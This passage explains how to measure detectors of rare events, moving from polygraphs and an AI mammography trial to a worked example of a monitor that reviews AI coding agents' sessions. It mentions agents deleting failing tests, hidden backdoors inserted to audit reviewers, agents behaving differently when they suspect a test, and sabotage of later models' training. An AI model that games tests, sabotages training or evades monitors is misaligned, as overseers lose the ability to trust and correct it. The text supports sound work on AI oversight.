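The Department of Energy later cut its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing 2,500 people at the sensitive threshold would still produce about 400 false alarms. Precision would improve only if spies were more common in the posts still subject to testing.

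### A breast-screening trial at real prevalence

A trial in ordinary practice avoids having to forecast how people will behave when targets are rare. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial, the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast-cancer screening.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists were told to view these marks only after their own reading.

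The table includes the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Later cancers are those that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
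| False alarms (women called back who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists working with AI found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The women studied were those who normally attend screening, so these figures don't have to be adjusted for a different prevalence.

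The false-alarm rate stayed low because radiologists overruled most of the AI's warnings. The AI gave 3,800 examinations the top score. Even if these had included every cancer found at screening or later, only about 11% of the women with that score would have had cancer. Radiologists had instructions to call back everyone in the riskiest 1% or so unless the warning was obviously false, but they called back only 39% of these women. A test of the AI alone could not have predicted the trial's precision.

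The designers also tried to use the effect of prevalence. Radiologists saw the risk scores, so they knew that cancer was unlikely in some examinations and much more likely in others. Hernström and colleagues hoped that radiologists would therefore be less likely to call back low-risk women and more likely to call back high-risk ones. The trial can't show how much this contributed, because it introduced the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers at the same time.

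This design could have made radiologists careless. About 92% of the examinations in the AI group scored 9 or less, and one radiologist read each of these, knowing that the system had not given it the top score. These radiologists were in effect reviewing AI output that was rarely wrong. If they had become careless, more cancers should have appeared later. Slightly fewer did, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly met the trial's standard, which allowed up to 20% more, but it does not show that AI reduced later cancers.

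The rise in the hit rate therefore comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues count a cancer as missed only if it was found later. The reported rates imply about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so the control group probably had dozens of undetected cancers. If it also had 420 in total, its hit rate was only 62%.

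Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. But most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the AI group had no more low-grade early cancers of the milk ducts than the control group. The results come from one AI product in a country where few women are called back for more tests, and radiologists elsewhere may not overrule its warnings as often.

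## What a fair test for rare flaws needs

The Swedish trial measured misses and false alarms in ordinary practice, but it took years and more than 100,000 women. Most evaluators have to make do with a set of cases they collect themselves. How well such a set predicts a detector's performance depends mainly on how many clean cases it has and how accurate their labels are.

The example here is a monitor that reviews the sessions of AI coding agents. One session in 1,000 is flawed, for instance because the agent deleted a test that its program failed.

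### A test with 30,000 clean sessions

Evaluators who drew sessions at random would have to read about 300,000 to find 300 flawed ones. Collecting flawed and clean sessions separately takes less work. Suppose they gather 300 flawed sessions from past incidents and staged misbehaviour, and 30,000 clean sessions from recent work. If the monitor flags 240 of the flawed sessions and 15 of the clean ones, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 0.05%.

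On the test itself, 240 of 255 alarms are true, a precision of 94%. But flawed sessions are ten times as common in the test as in real work. At the real prevalence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.0005} \approx 62\%.$$

Fifteen false alarms is a small number, and another 30,000 clean sessions might have produced ten or twenty. The 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 8 to 25, which puts precision between 49% and 74%. The hit rate is uncertain too, at 75% to 84%, but that range moves precision only between 60% and 63%. Adding clean sessions would therefore narrow the range for precision much more than adding flawed ones. With 100 false alarms on 200,000 clean sessions, the interval for precision would be 57% to 66%.

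These intervals assume that false alarms are independent. If ten of the fifteen came from one project with an odd build script, the test provides much less information than fifteen independent false alarms would. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related cases and recalculate the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, resampled whole papers 10,000 times to get its intervals. Here, evaluators could resample whole projects.

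### When a test shows no false alarms

A smaller test might have only 200 clean sessions, with no false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate is then 0% and the calculated precision is 100%.

To find out how high the true rate $f$ could be, start with the chance that a monitor raises no false alarm on $n$ independent clean sessions, which is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

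$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$, so the limit is about $3/n$, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed their operations had no deaths or complications.

If a detector raises no false alarms in 200 clean sessions, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is 1.5%. With a hit rate of 80%, its precision could then be as low as 5%. The evaluators would need about 3,750 clean sessions without a false alarm to show that at least half of the alarms will be true, and about 34,000 to show that 90% will be true.

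Published tests can be smaller still. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents, reports a false-positive rate of 0% because the system's default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The same 50 actions were enough to show that the strictest settings were impractical, because those settings blocked 18 of them.

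The upper limit is a worst case, so it can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. Suppose another monitor raised 300 false alarms on 30,000 clean sessions. Its rate is 1%, with an upper limit of about 1.1%, so a team that compared upper limits would choose it over the monitor with no false alarms on 200 sessions. But if every false-alarm rate was equally likely before the test, there is an 87% chance that the monitor with no false alarms has a rate below 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can mislead people in this way when they use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends starting from what is already known, such as results for similar detectors, and using the whole range of likely values.

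*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several worst cases makes the problem worse. If a team assumes a false-alarm rate and a hit rate that each have only a 5% chance of being that bad, the chance that both are is about 1 in 400.

### Where the clean sessions come from

The best source of clean sessions is a random sample of the traffic the monitor will review, from the same agents and the same period. However, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 flawed sessions, and the monitor would correctly flag about 24 of them. If the evaluators counted these as false alarms, they would record 39 instead of 15, and their estimate of precision would drop from 62% to 38%.

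The evaluators can correct most of this by reading the 39 flagged sessions. The six or so flawed sessions that the monitor didn't flag stay in the sample, but they barely affect the false-alarm rate. If the evaluators then test a second monitor on the same sample, they have to read the sessions it flags as well. Otherwise, any flawed session that only the second monitor found would be counted as a false alarm.

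The people who read these sessions shouldn't know which ones the monitor flagged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended items were real, and people recorded their own answers on a form that showed the model's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people's answers towards the verdict. Mixing some unflagged sessions in with the flagged ones and hiding the verdicts avoids the problem.

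A random sample contains hard negatives in their usual proportion, but perhaps too few to study. The evaluators might add 1,000 more, such as sessions in which the user asked the agent to delete a test. If the monitor flags 20 of these, its false-alarm rate on hard negatives is 2%. Pooling them with the 30,000 would give a rate of 0.11%, which wouldn't apply to any real workplace. The evaluators should report the rate for the random sample separately from the rate for the added cases, because the mix of clean cases can change precision as much as it did for detectors of hijacked agents.

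The flawed sessions need variety too, and some should contain flaws that someone has tried to disguise. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* gives an extreme example. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text in each hijacked session lowered the combined model's hit rate from 77% to 3%, because the model had learned to associate short tool outputs with hijacking.

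### Flawed sessions labelled clean

Random samples of real traffic are at least mostly clean when flaws are rare. Labels can be much worse if the sessions come from a source where flaws are more common, or from a collection that somebody else labelled. If a share $e$ of the "clean" cases are actually flawed, the measured false-alarm rate is

$$f' = (1-e)f + eh.$$

If 1% of the 30,000 sessions are mislabelled, 300 of them are flawed. The monitor correctly flags 240 of these and wrongly flags about 15 of the others. Its measured false-alarm rate is then 0.85%, which is 17 times the true rate, and its calculated precision falls from 62% to 9%. A monitor that caught every flaw and never raised a false alarm would look even worse, with a measured false-alarm rate of 1%. Mislabelling 1% of the flawed cases has much less effect, since it can lower the hit rate by only about one percentage point.

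An error rate of 1% isn't high for human readers. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. They disagreed on 8 others, and 7 of those had a real defect that one reader had missed. The second reader therefore missed defects in at least 6 of the 71 conversations they considered clean, which is more than 8%.

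Checking a random sample of the clean labels is a weak safeguard. If a second reader found no flaws in 1,000 sessions labelled clean, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the clean labels could still be wrong. That would add 0.24 percentage points to the measured false-alarm rate, nearly five times the true rate. Rereading every apparent false alarm is much more efficient, because there are only 255 and 240 of them are the mislabelled sessions.

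### Labels from another detector

When an existing detector labels the test cases, its mistakes end up in the labels. Suppose a company can't have people read a million sessions, so it labels them with an older monitor that has the same error rates as the one above. The monitor flags 1,300 sessions, of which 800 are flawed, and labels the other 998,700 clean, although 200 of those are flawed too. The company then tests two monitors against these labels.

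| Monitor tested | Measured hit rate | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The older monitor itself | 100% | 0 |
| A monitor that makes no mistakes | 62% | 200 |

The test ranks the flawless monitor below the older one that supplied the labels. A monitor trained to imitate the older one would also score very well.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how inaccurate such labels can be. They ran a detector of sudden price moves on trading records from three sets of dates to find the times of US economic announcements. Official calendars later showed which detections were real.

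| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 0% |
| The first Friday of each month | 82% | 9% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10% | 82% |

A scaling error made the detector fire on about 36% of ordinary dates. Nobody could have discovered this from the first set, because it had no ordinary dates. Someone who averaged the detector's precision on the first two sets would have expected about 95% on the third, but it was 18%.

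Without the official calendars, the false detections would have looked like any others. Huang and colleagues found that these false detections weakened the measured price reaction by one common statistic and strengthened it by another. This contradicts the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that such errors can only weaken an effect and so make results conservative. Huang and colleagues recommend using independently published labels wherever they exist, and measuring precision on the kind of cases the detector will examine.

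### What to report

A report on the monitor should include:

- **The hit rate at a capped false-alarm rate.** The cap should follow from the alarm budget. A team that can read two alarms per 1,000 sessions, and expects about one of them to be true, can afford a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.
- **Precision at several prevalences.** Nobody knows the exact prevalence before the monitor is in use, and it will differ between companies.
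- **Alarms per 1,000 sessions.** These have to fit the alarm budget.
- **Raw counts and intervals.** "15 of 30,000" and "0 of 200" show how much evidence there is, which "0.05%" and "0%" do not.
- **A threshold fixed before the test.** Developers should choose it on separate sessions.
- **The same scores for detectors that always or never raise an alarm.** These show which scores a useless detector can match.

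Developers have to choose the threshold before they see the test scores. If they set it just above the highest score among 200 clean test sessions, the test will show no false alarms, however poor the monitor is. But the next clean session has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring higher than all 200, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. At that rate, if about 1 in 1,000 sessions is flawed, a monitor with a hit rate of 80% would have a precision of about 14%.

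The table gives the results for the main example. The alarms and accuracy are for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in false alarms.

| | Monitor | Always raises an alarm | Never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% (240 of 300) | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05% (15 of 30,000) | 100% | 0% |
| Alarms per 1,000 sessions | 1.3 | 1,000 | 0 |
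| Precision at 1 in 100 | 94% (91% to 97%) | 1% | Undefined |
| Precision at 1 in 1,000 | 62% (49% to 74%) | 0.1% | Undefined |
| Precision at 1 in 10,000 | 14% (9% to 22%) | 0.01% | Undefined |
| Accuracy | 99.93% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

### Finding misses in live use

Once the monitor is running, staff can measure its precision by reading the sessions it flags. Misses are harder to count because they are among the unflagged sessions, which staff have no reason to read. In a month with 1,000,000 sessions, the monitor would flag about 800 flawed sessions and 500 clean ones. The other 200 flawed sessions would be among the 998,700 it didn't flag.

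An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions has an 82% chance of finding no flaws. If it finds none, the rule of three still allows up to 0.3% of unflagged sessions, or about 3,000, to be flawed. The monitor's hit rate could then be as low as 21%. Staff would have to read 50,000 unflagged sessions to find about ten misses.

*Sampling by score* makes audits more efficient. Staff read a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, then weight each flaw they find by one divided by the chance of reading that session. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions contain 150 of the 200 misses. Reading 1,000 of these would turn up about 15 flaws, each counted as ten. But the method doesn't help with flaws the monitor scores low. Another 1,000 sessions from the remaining 988,700 would probably contain no flaw, and finding none would still be consistent with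 nearly 3,000 misses.

If there are few enough sessions, people can read all of them. Zhang and colleagues describe a batch of 100 conversations in which the ordering agent's automatic check raised no alarm, but people who read the whole batch confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. None of these notes caused an alarm, because the check fails a conversation only if the agent crashes or breaks a fixed rule. An evaluator who tested only the model's notes would have greatly overestimated the check's hit rate.

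### Inserting flaws

Staff don't have to search for *inserted flaws*, because they know where they put them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies place known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of their internal agents. The companies would then report the share that both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has already tested automatic reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI this way. They know of no published test of the human reviewers.

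Filtering and human review could miss many of the flaws a monitor flags. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 sessions a week, and people read about 50 of them after automatic filtering. If a monitor flags 80% of inserted flaws, the filter keeps half of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of what remains, the whole process catches 28% of the inserted flaws, while a test of the monitor alone would give 80%.

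Inserted flaws take up reviewers' time. To measure how well reviewers recognise flaws, a company could test them on 100 inserted ones by using ten of the 50 weekly review places for ten weeks. Reviewers would read a fifth fewer real alarms during that time. Staff also have to make sure that an inserted backdoor never reaches a working product.

The resulting hit rate applies only to flaws like the inserted ones, and Pistillo and colleagues expect it to be too high because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Inserted flaws also don't show how common real ones are. Companies should therefore count alarms from tests separately from alarms in ordinary use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alarms from OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents came from internal attempts to provoke misbehaviour. The share of those alarms that were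 true is therefore a poor measure of the monitor's precision on ordinary sessions.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The share of sessions that the monitor flags, 0.13%, is higher than the share that are flawed, 0.10%. If the two error rates are known, evaluators can work back from one to the other. Let $a$ be the share of items flagged. It is made up of true and false alarms, so

$$a = \pi h + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi = \frac{a-f}{h-f}.$$

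This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. For the monitor, it gives (0.0013 − 0.0005) / (0.8 − 0.0005), or 0.1%, the true rate.

The two rates are themselves estimates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to allow for this. If there are $N$ live sessions, $m_c$ clean test cases and $m_f$ flawed ones, the variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

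$$\frac{1}{(h-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{N} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_c} + \pi^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{m_f}\right].$$

With a million live sessions and the test described above, the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.07% to 0.13%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for 90% of the variance. Uncertainty from the 300 flawed cases accounts for only 3%, because the formula multiplies that term by the square of the prevalence. For a fixed number of test cases, about 56 clean cases for each flawed one gives the shortest interval in this example.

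Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about ten cases of each kind to find the best split. That works for common errors, but ten clean sessions would almost certainly produce no false alarms here. A team would have to plan from the results of similar monitors instead.

The correction fails if the evaluators have only the test that produced no false alarms in 200 clean sessions. The false-alarm rate could then be anything from 0% to 1.5%, a range 15 times as wide as the prevalence they want to estimate. The corrected prevalence is 0.16% if the false-alarm rate is 0%, and −1.7% if it is 1.5%.

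Negative estimates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates on a set of film recommendations was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero. Its judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of review comments as similar, so the estimate becomes zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of pairs. A reader could easily take that zero as evidence that there were no similar pairs.

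*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the hit rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. That difference is the score Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts. If a detector never raises an alarm, the corrected prevalence is zero or negative however many flaws there are. Zhang and colleagues got this result for the batch with 23 confirmed defects.

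A company whose staff read all the alarms can avoid most of these problems. Staff can estimate the number of flawed sessions by dividing the number of true alarms by the hit rate, so 800 true alarms at a hit rate of 80% imply 1,000 flawed sessions. This method doesn't require a false-alarm rate, and the 95% interval is only about 9% either way. It still assumes that the monitor catches real flaws as often as it caught the ones in the test.

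### Choosing a threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If a session has probability $p$ of being flawed, given its score, the expected cost of raising an alarm is $(1-p)C_F$ and the expected cost of staying silent is $pC_M$. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

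Suppose a false alarm takes half an hour to check and a miss causes 100 hours of repairs, 200 times as much. An alarm is then worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above about 0.5%, assuming people always recognise true alarms. If they recognise only 70% of them, an alarm saves 30% less, and the chance of a flaw must be above about 0.7%.

A monitor's scores are seldom accurate probabilities, so a team compares thresholds by counting. The first row below shows results for the monitor from the example, and the other two show invented results for lower thresholds. Each row covers 1,000,000 sessions, 1,000 of them flawed.

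| Threshold | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra flaw caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 500 | 62% | 0.6 |
| Middle | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 95 |
| Low | 950 | 49,950 | 2% | 799 |

If one miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the middle threshold is best, even though 92% of its alarms are false. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 95 false alarms for each extra flaw found, which is below 200, but moving on to the low threshold adds 799.

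The low threshold raises an average of about 53 false alarms for each flaw it catches. This is well below the break-even point of 200, so the low threshold is better than having no monitor. But its total loss from false alarms and misses is twice that of the middle threshold, so choosing between them by the average would give the wrong answer.

The best threshold also depends on prevalence. If only 1 session in 10,000 were flawed, the middle threshold would raise about 950 more false alarms for each extra flaw it caught, and the high threshold would be best.

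### When a miss would be catastrophic

Some missed flaws would be far worse than 100 hours of repairs. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an AI agent could sabotage the training or testing of later models, so that each generation passes on its faults to a more capable one. If missing such sabotage did as much harm as 100,000 false alarms, all three thresholds would be too high. Reading every session would be justified, because finding the last 50 flaws would add only about 19,000 false alarms per flaw.

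The case for accepting many false alarms is strong but limited. When the stakes are high enough, people in other settings accept odds about as low as a precision of 2%, which means only one alarm in 50 is real. A team that insists on high precision may be choosing to miss the cases it most needs to catch.

However, the cost rule ignores reviewers' limited time. Reading a million sessions a month at half an hour each would take more than 3,000 full-time staff. If a team can read only 1,000 alarms and picks them at random, it would find about 620 flaws with the high threshold, 83 with the middle one and 19 with the low one. Reviewers may also miss more of the true alarms when most alarms are false, as people do when they search for rare targets.

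This reply is much weaker if reviewers start with the highest scores, because the first 1,000 alarms are the same at every threshold and a lower threshold only lengthens the unread part of the list. This order works best if the score reflects the possible harm as well as the chance of a flaw. A 1% chance of sabotaged training should come before a 50% chance of a badly named file. A company can also respond to weaker alarms without using a reviewer's time, for example by pausing the agent or running a test to confirm the flaw.

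Long queues still cause delay, and an agent can do more damage before anyone reviews its alarm. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the time from an agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident set off 5,000 alarms at once, a team that reads 50 a week would need almost two years to read them all.

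### Official guidance

Little official guidance exists on how to measure any of this. The main US document is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers.

The document identifies many of the same difficulties. Correct labels for live data often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Organisations don't know where to set the thresholds that trigger a review, and human review is expensive. One participant called the recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". But the document's purpose is to list problems, so it doesn't prescribe a measure of false alarms, a minimum number of clean cases or a method for estimating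 misses. It lists how to balance automatic monitoring with human checks as an open question.

US rules in other fields are more specific. Pistillo and colleagues point out that airport screeners must look for inserted images of weapons, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows, or face sanctions. They propose a similar test for AI companies.

Neither of the two measures proposed for human and automatic review counts false alarms directly, although a large number of them would show up as longer delays. A reporting standard could fix this with little extra work by also including the number of alarms per 1,000 sessions and the share of a random sample of alarms that proved true.
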